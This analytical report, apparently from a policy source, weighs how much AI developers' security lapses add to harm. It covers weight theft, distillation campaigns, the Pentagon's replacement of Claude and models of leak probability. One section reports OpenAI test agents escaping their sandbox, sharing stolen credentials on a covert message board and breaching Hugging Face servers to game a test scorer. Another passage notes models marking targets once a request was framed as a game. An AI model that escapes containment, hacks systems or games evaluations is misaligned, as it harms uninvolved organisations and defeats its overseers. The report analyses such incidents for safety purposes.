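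Brundage therefore proposes to guard the weights of the most capable models very well and to accept that many research secrets will leak. Weights are easier to guard because the files are huge and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If a developer limited outgoing data to a hypothetical one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy it. Under the same limit, a thief could copy a gigabyte of customer records in about 17 minutes, and the limit would not stop corrupted data from coming in. A developer could protect its weights well and still be exposed to most of the other harms in this section.

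Brundage wants to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. When an equal model is free, a thief who only wants a capable model has no reason to steal one, and Brundage accepts that some weights are not worth guarding. He says others always will be, such as those of models trained on very sensitive data, and that the industry should now develop the technology to protect them. This is a good reason not to discount every lapse, because security takes years to build and a developer has to start before it finishes a model that needs it.

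*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets a similar condition. It recommends that developers prevent outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical AI software if AI could rapidly improve itself to the point of catastrophe. Neither work supports maximum security for every model. But Brundage's comparison between stealing and rebuilding applies only to thieves who want the model. A developer whose model has free equivalents could reasonably spend less on guarding its weights, but would still need to protect its customers' data, check its training data and contain its own agents.

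### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking in. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of this in February. In September it reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report. One Alibaba campaign was more than nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined.

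| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

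Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of the methods also exposed other people's conversations. ClawBeat reports that developers secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and bought transcripts from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that transcript sales are particularly hard to stop because the original users may have had legitimate accounts.

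OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. It said Chinese developers had gone beyond copying a model's written reasoning and now combined generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on which answers were better.

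DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo. China's government has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse these companies of training on others' work without permission. The American developer Thinking Machines reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for one of its own models. These criticisms weaken the companies' complaint about fairness, but they don't affect whether the copying took place or how much it helped.

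It is still unclear how much distillation helped Chinese AI firms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. The White House memo claimed only that copied models could appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks", as ASIS International reports. An article in Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Engineering could still have contributed a large share of them.

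Distillation makes theft less important to a rival developer, because it yields useful training material at little risk. But using that material takes computing power, skilled staff and a model of one's own to train, and a criminal gang has none of these. Brundage also doubts that distillation copies everything. He wrote that even if DeepSeek's R1 had learned partly from OpenAI's o1, it fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests.

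Distillation probably also brings substitutes forward, which makes later thefts appear less harmful. In the earlier worked example, defenders halve the danger every two months. If distillation brings a free substitute after four months instead of eight, the public causes about 8.5 incidents instead of about 2. A theft that criminals fully exploit from month 1 until the substitute arrives then adds about 16 incidents instead of 22. The theft appears to cause about six fewer incidents, but only because distillation has already caused those six, and the total is about 24 either way.

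GLM-5.3, the strongest free alternative in the earlier comparisons, comes from one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. Distillation may have made the model available sooner, though perhaps only slightly.

Anthropic adds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since the distillation campaigns targeted coding and reasoning and did not need to copy refusals. But a developer that distills a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and GLM-5.2 did refuse some.

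### The Hugging Face breach

Distillation still fits the premise that lapses do harm by passing on capabilities, but the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 does not. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to see the most they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on such tasks began looking for answers outside the test.

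OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July they got onto the internet through flaws in an internal software service, which they also turned into a message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' publicly exposed login credentials and shared them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored stolen material in an account at another company and used a customer's application at the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack.

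Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

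The most common reason for attacking Hugging Face in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

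Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning. Others objected at first, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling them to.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an agent test that was using the same service, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, although its security leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

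Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and review a record of more than 17,000 events. Its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's intent matters for blame, but it did not change the work Hugging Face had to do.

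The evidence for what the agents did is fairly strong. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, read from a set of about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. But OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. This excluded the missed warnings in May and June, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. On both, the public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings.

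SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against reading too much into the breach, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and was not observing its products' normal behavior. OpenAI's later tests support this, since the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This should reassure ChatGPT's users more than it reassures the companies that agents might reach from a test, because developers will keep testing models with reduced safeguards.

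In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These range from lesser misconduct to serious break-ins, so not all are comparable to the OpenAI incident.

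### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test in July, locked away the research model's weights and ended all training and use of that model. It paused some training of models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. It also began to isolate test machines more strictly, cut their internet access and tighten control over who and what can reach its model weights. Many of these measures would also hinder a human thief. A developer that cut back on them because its model had free equivalents would therefore make it easier for its own agents to escape.

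OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably too favorable, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, it already had such monitors in July and had not applied them to these tests.

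OpenAI says the changes have caused significant costs and delays, as Brundage would expect. But extending an existing monitor to more tests is a modest requirement compared with the isolated networks and special buildings that RAND's highest security level calls for.

### What others could have done and what they would have done

Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that breaches like this were possible with technology available well beyond the leading laboratories. "We don't even have to use the latest models," he said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. He said he had seen similar results at Tolmo, which works with such agents, but the article gives no details that an outsider could check.

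Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) took a narrower view that same week. It agreed that the ability was no surprise. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, but several tests had already shown that the best models could find flaws and combine them to take over realistic networks. However, it judged that open-weight models were not yet at this level. Both views can be right, because Suiche did not say that his agents used open-weight models. His claim also became easier to believe a month later, when GLM-5.3 came out and nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits for Chrome.

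The agents' conduct was harder to foresee than their ability. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. There had been at least one hint of such conduct. Epoch AI mentions that after UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model tried to get into the test's own infrastructure. If OpenAI could foresee the agents' ability, it had more reason to contain them properly, which counts against the company.

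Suiche's remark, even if it is entirely correct, is about what others could have done. To discount the breach, someone would have to show that others would have done it, which also requires a motive, a decision to attack Hugging Face and success at about the same time. Suppose the damage can happen only once, and let *q* be the chance that somebody else would have caused it anyway. The expected harm that the lapse adds is

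*H × (1 − q)*

where *H* is the harm done. If 50 groups had the ability and each had an independent 1% chance of carrying out such an attack in the period, *q* would be about 40%, and the lapse would still add about 60% of the harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how far widespread ability can be from near-certain harm.

The little evidence available suggests that *q* was low in July. Hugging Face said the attack was unlike anything it had handled before. A criminal would not have broken in to learn how an AI test's scorer worked, but might well have wanted the credentials and private code.

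The formula also favors OpenAI, because most damage of this kind can happen more than once. If a gang had attacked Hugging Face in September, the company would have suffered two breaches. The one real offset is that Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, which may have saved it from a worse attack by someone who meant harm. That was luck, and OpenAI could have provided the same benefit by reporting the flaws privately.

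Wider access to comparable models makes accidents of this kind more likely. Anyone who runs a capable open-weight model as an agent in a badly sealed environment could lose control of it, and may have fewer people monitoring it than OpenAI had. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-weight ones, to reach similar ability soon.

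## Military and state users

Large armies are probably the users best able to replace one developer's model with another. They have money and computing power, several companies compete to supply them, and some governments have strong developers at home. A developer that refuses to supply an army, or spends heavily to keep its weights from a foreign one, may therefore achieve very little.

An army can buy access to a model from its developer, download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, or steal one. Although a developer's refusal of an army's contract is not a security lapse, it raises the same question as a theft, namely whether the army could have obtained an equally good model anyway. Part of the answer became public during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

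### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's military policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

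In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

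Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not give way within three days, he would either blacklist it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security.

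Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

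The courts disagreed about the two designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one on 26 March, observing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation because it was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It upheld that designation two to one on 25 September. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety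 restrictions into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case over the blacklisting, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

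That same day the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company forbids using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two restrictions Judge Lin found at the centre of the dispute.

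### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Claude was hard to remove because Palantir, a defence technology company, had built it into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use Maven to search satellite images and drone footage. They fed the results to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera. They kept using it in the bombing of Iran after Trump's order.

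By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, just over a month after the six months from Trump's order had run out.

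Officials and insiders give different accounts of the move. Michael said in September that Maven had switched "months ago". Several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and some said it had used Claude through Maven during the dispute. Michael had reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, but several were anonymous and some may have preferred Claude. Both sides agree that some Claude work continued into September.

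In an emergency, an army could change models in less than seven months. The Pentagon was fighting a war and had given itself six months, and Judge Lin had suspended the wider ban, although she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Even so, the delay suggests that replacing a model takes more than finding one with similar test scores. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that it showed such models are "not just plug and play".

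The replacement developers agreed to terms closer to those the Pentagon wanted. In January Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in Judge Lin's order. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the safety layer does. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that contract records The Intercept obtained by suing show close ties between the military and all four developers, including Anthropic.

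Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said replacing Claude had no effect on operations. Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. Neither Michael nor Sankar published measurements. A former senior official told the BBC that some people had been worried about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools, but did not say whether the worries proved justified.

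The refusal does not seem to have stopped any military operation, and Anthropic never intended it to. Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon ended up with several suppliers instead of one. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often.

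### Open-weight models run in-house

An army that downloads a model can use it without the developer's agreement, and the developer can't cut off access later. The best-known example is ChatBIT, a Chinese tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters described a research paper about it in November 2024. Its creators built it from Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

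Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the weights back. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Their paper is good evidence that they built the tool, but poor evidence that soldiers used it. Meta replied that a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI, which is a version of the argument for discounting lapses.

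Chinese developers soon made that reply more convincing. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen of that year's tenders from Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a DeepSeek-powered combat-support vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders are stronger evidence than a research paper because they show that a military body meant to spend money, but they do not show that the supplier delivered anything. A manufacturer's presentation is partly advertising, and no independent test of these systems in combat is public.

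The American military also has an open-weight option. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar said Claude's replacements included open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, alongside models from xAI, OpenAI and Google. He did not say how much of the work Nemotron does. Since the Pentagon can also buy stronger closed models, it may use Nemotron only where cost, speed or control matters more than ability.

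This history supports discounting security lapses for ordinary military work. If Meta had kept Llama 2 secret, the Chinese army would have lacked one American model in 2024, and by the following year it could use a better Chinese one. Both models were published, however, so they show that an army can find a useful model without stealing one, but not whether it would still want the strongest model in a rival's data centre.

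### Which safeguards survive on a closed network

A military network with no outside connection also shuts out the developer. According to Judge Lin's order, Claude Gov's monitoring system recorded a risk score for each request but could not block any, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the requests. Anthropic's bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance were contract terms that it had no technical way to enforce on a model already in use.

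| Safeguard | Ordinary Claude service | Claude Gov | Open-weight or stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Some | Only until the army removes them |
| Filters that can block a request | Yes | No | Only if the army adds them |
| Monitoring by the developer | Yes | No | No |
| Usage policy | Yes | Yes, with fewer restrictions | A licence for some open models, nothing for stolen ones |
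| Developer can cut off access | Yes | Not to a model already installed | No |

An army with a contract was almost as free from the developer's supervision as someone who had stolen the model would be. The main differences were that the army could be sued for breaking the contract and depended on the developer for the next model.

The two courts disagreed about how much that dependence matters. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The evidence before Judge Lin showed that it could not, because a deployed model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. The government later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could in theory supply updates. It reasoned that a company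 willing to enforce its contract through training might produce a model that would "fail to engage" when a defence system needed it.

The court cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. The example in Judge Lin's order is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff had been using the commercial version. Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before they approve it, so they would probably notice refusals of common tasks, but they could miss a refusal that occurred only in rare circumstances.

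In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer supports the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. An open-weight model removes that uncertainty, because nobody can withdraw it and the army can train away its refusals. But the army then has to do without the developer's help and later improvements.

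Regulation doesn't necessarily replace the safeguards that are lost when an army runs a model on a closed network. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The remaining restraints are therefore mostly those the army places on itself. Domestic law, military lawyers and commanders still limit how it uses a model, but they do so equally whether the model was bought, downloaded or stolen.

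### When theft would still help a state

A government rarely needs to steal models from its own developers because it can pay them or, as Hegseth threatened to do, compel them. Theft is useful mainly against foreign developers that will not sell. If the Chinese army could not steal an American model, its realistic alternatives would be Chinese models, which are some months behind American ones at hacking and so may not meet the condition of equal success.

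How much that gap matters depends on whether the army can afford to fail. Suppose its hackers want to enter one particular network and will keep trying until they either succeed or get caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure exposes the operation with probability *d*, the chance that they get in before anyone notices is

*p / (p + (1 − p)d)*

The table's success rates for a leading closed model and Kimi K3 come from the British government's simulated network attack, but its figures for the risk of exposure are invented.

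| Chance that a failure exposes the operation | Model that succeeds 70% of the time | Model that succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% | 18% |
| 100% | 70% | 10% |

Stealing the better model helps a great deal against an alert defender, but if nobody is monitoring the network, the weaker model eventually gets in and the theft only saves time. However, a Chinese agency could use a better model than Kimi K3, and expert staff would raise the success rate. If the agency's own model and staff already succeeded half the time, their chance of entering the network at a 50% risk of exposure would be 67%. Stealing the better model would raise it to 82%. This gain is modest for one operation but could be worthwhile if the agency attacks many important networks.

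Stealing a model looks less useful for targeting, because an army has to connect it to maps, cameras and databases and train people to use it. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move all its work from Claude to other models, with the new suppliers' help. If a foreign army took that long to put a stolen model into service, a free or domestic equivalent could be available by then. The army might move faster by starting with one headquarters. A small hacking team has much less to connect and could start within days, so a short lead is worth more to it than to an army.

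A state cannot use a domestic model to find the weaknesses of its enemy's model. If it knew that the enemy used a certain model to sort satellite images, it could test thousands of decoys and camouflage patterns against a stolen copy, which could help protect its tanks in a war. The results would become less valuable when the enemy changed models, which is another advantage of having several suppliers.

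### Does a refusal only shift the work?

Some people say a developer's refusal matters little because the work moves to another supplier. Others say it can still affect how well and how quickly the army works, what other developers consider acceptable, and how much bargaining power they have. The selection of bombing targets is a good test of these views because Claude was used for it and other models then replaced Claude.

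The work moved to rival models, and analysts who had used Claude to pick out possible targets in Maven could use ChatGPT or Grok instead. Anthropic had not refused to allow targeting in which a human makes the final decision, so the dispute ended its part in work it had been willing to do. It had refused to allow autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans, but its refusal does not stop the Pentagon from using a rival's model for them. Limits on those uses now depend on the law and on whatever the rivals agreed to. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has since used a rival's model for either.

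The choice of model could still affect who gets killed. On 28 February an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Bloomberg reported that some of the staff involved had relied too heavily on the AI in Palantir's Maven software, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The AI testing company Vals later asked several models to mark military targets on public satellite photographs of the site, which show a wall between the school and a neighbouring military compound. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model.

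Suppose there are 100 similar schools and a rival model marks 40% of them, a figure invented for this example. If human reviewers catch nine errors in ten, about seven schools remain on the target list with Claude and four with the rival. If the reviewers trust the software too much and catch only half, about 35 and 20 remain. In this example, changing models reduces the number of errors left on the list, but careful review reduces it more.

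On this test the Pentagon would have done better without Claude. A company's refusal may therefore affect quality, as claimed, but not necessarily in the way the company expects. The test was much simpler than real targeting, and Vals sometimes asked for exactly three targets, which may have pushed the models to name something. The results don't show that any of these models contributed to the Minab strike. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and repeated that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei had told the Pentagon much the same, and the finding supports him on that point, even though his company's model did worst.

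In the same experiments, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also marked targets. The models rarely refused, and those that did often complied once Vals described the battlefield as a game. An army that wanted help with targeting could easily have switched to another model from an American or Chinese supplier, or downloaded one for free.

The effect on speed was probably real but temporary. Moving to new models took months of work, but the analysts kept Claude for most of that time, so they may never have gone without a model. How the military installs a model can also matter more than who made it. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the military's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email.

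Anthropic's refusal has not established a norm among suppliers. The Pentagon made "any lawful use" a standard term, and OpenAI, Google and xAI signed contracts. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one. Evidently some employees of the Pentagon's other suppliers did not consider the matter settled. Their employers, however, had seen what happened to Anthropic, and a loss of billions of dollars would discourage most boards from refusing too.

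Anthropic's bargaining power depended on how far ahead its models were. The Pentagon could do without Claude because several rivals were available, though Michael still wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". Claude Mythos Preview was harder to replace when Anthropic announced it in April. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using it that month, while the government was in court defending the blacklist. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", Freedom Bunker reports. A developer whose model is hard to replace can ask for conditions that a supplier of ordinary models cannot, but only until a rival catches up or someone steals the weights.

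## One developer's share of a risk that many create

The Pentagon could replace Claude because several companies sold similar models, and a thief who fails to steal one developer's model can likewise try another's. So the harm added by one company's lapse depends on how well its rivals guard their models. If only added harm matters, as in the first premise of the argument for discounting lapses, a careless developer can excuse itself by pointing to other careless developers, and each of them can do the same.

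### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose several developers hold equally dangerous models, nobody has published an equivalent, and a single leak is enough to put the capability in criminal hands. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that developer *i* leaks its model in the months before a free equivalent would have appeared anyway. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

*1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)*

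Each term in brackets is the chance that one developer keeps its model safe, and ∏ multiplies the terms to give the chance that every developer does. The table uses five developers with an invented 20% chance each.

| Change | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One developer halves its risk | 63% |
| One developer becomes perfectly secure | 59% |
| All five halve their risk | 41% |

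A modest security standard that every developer meets would do more for the public than perfect security at one developer. Halving the risk at all five developers lowers the overall chance by 26 percentage points, while eliminating it at one lowers the chance by 8. Halving the risk is probably also much easier than eliminating it, since RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach its highest security level.

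The 8 points are the developer's own chance of leaking multiplied by the chance that none of the other four leaks, or 0.2 × 0.8⁴. In this formula, an equivalent open-weight model counts as a developer that is certain to leak. The chance that nobody else leaks is then zero and the overall chance of a leak is 100%, so securing one developer, or even all five, doesn't reduce the risk from that capability. People who discount lapses are right about this case, provided the open-weight model would serve the attacker in question as well. This doesn't apply to a newer model on the same servers that nobody has matched.

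The overall figure can also be the same when the risk differs widely between developers. If four of them had a 5% chance each and the fifth had a 60% chance, the total would again be 67%. Perfect security at one of the four careful developers would lower the total by less than 2 points, but at the careless developer it would lower the total to 19%. Only the careful developers could fairly say that their next expensive measure would hardly help the public.

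Security can also delay a leak that it doesn't prevent. If each of the five developers has a 4% chance of leaking in any month, the first leak comes after 5.4 months on average. Perfect security at one developer extends this to 6.6 months, and halving the risk at all five extends it to 10.4 months. In the earlier example, where defenders halve the danger every two months, each extra month removes almost 30% of the remaining danger.

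The formula assumes that a second leak does no further harm, which is often false. Williams and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a company weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak. They find that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They call the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because models with different strengths can do more harm together. The same doubts apply to stolen models. A gang may never hear that another developer's model is circulating privately, and a gang with two models can use each for what it does best.

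For some harms, one developer's lapse adds roughly the same amount of risk whatever other developers do. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, which together carry nearly twice the risk of one. They also expect accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, to increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Break-ins by developers' own agents, like the one at Hugging Face, add up in the same way.

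### When the same failure exposes several developers

The leaks may also not be independent, because developers can rent computers from the same companies, run the same software and hire the same contractors to test their models. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did so through a contractor.

Suppose that one testing contractor holds copies of all five models, and that the models can leak only through a break-in there, which would expose all five. If the chance of a break-in is 20%, the chance of at least one leak is also 20%, compared with 67% if each model had an independent 20% chance of leaking. But perfect security at one developer's own offices would do nothing to reduce this risk, while fixing the contractor's security would remove it entirely.

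A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose each developer's 20% comes from a 10% chance that the contractor fails and, if it doesn't, an 11% chance that the developer fails by itself.

| Outcome | Independent leaks | Shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model leaks | 67% | 50% |
| At least one leaks, after one developer protects its model completely | 59% | 44% |
| At least one leaks, after the contractor becomes secure | No contractor | 45% |
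| All five models leak | 0.03% | 10% |

One developer's security lowers the chance of a leak by about 6 percentage points here instead of 8, because its model tends to leak when the others do. Securing the contractor lowers that chance by slightly less, but it prevents nearly every case in which all five models leak at once and the thief can choose the best. It also helps all five developers, who could share the cost.

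A powerful attacker, like a shared contractor, can expose many developers at once. A state agency that finds a new flaw in widely used server software can use it against every developer that runs the software. A developer that patches the flaw protects only itself unless it also warns its rivals.

### Why both care and carelessness can last

In the independent case, a developer's security is worth most when the others are secure too. Suppose a leak does the public 100 units of harm, and a developer cares about that harm as much as about its own money.

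| Careless rivals | Chance of a leak if it is careless | Chance if it is perfectly secure | Harm its security prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 59% | 8 units |
| 3 | 59% | 49% | 10 units |
| 2 | 49% | 36% | 13 units |
| 1 | 36% | 20% | 16 units |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20 units |

If perfect security costs 12 units, the developer will pay for it when all its rivals are careful, but not when they are all careless, because it would then prevent only 8 units of harm. If every developer reasons this way, they can all remain careless or all remain careful. It is better for all of them to be careful, since this costs 60 units in total and prevents 67 units of harm, but no developer can bring it about alone. If two became secure together, each of the other three would have only two careless rivals, and security would then prevent more harm than it costs them.

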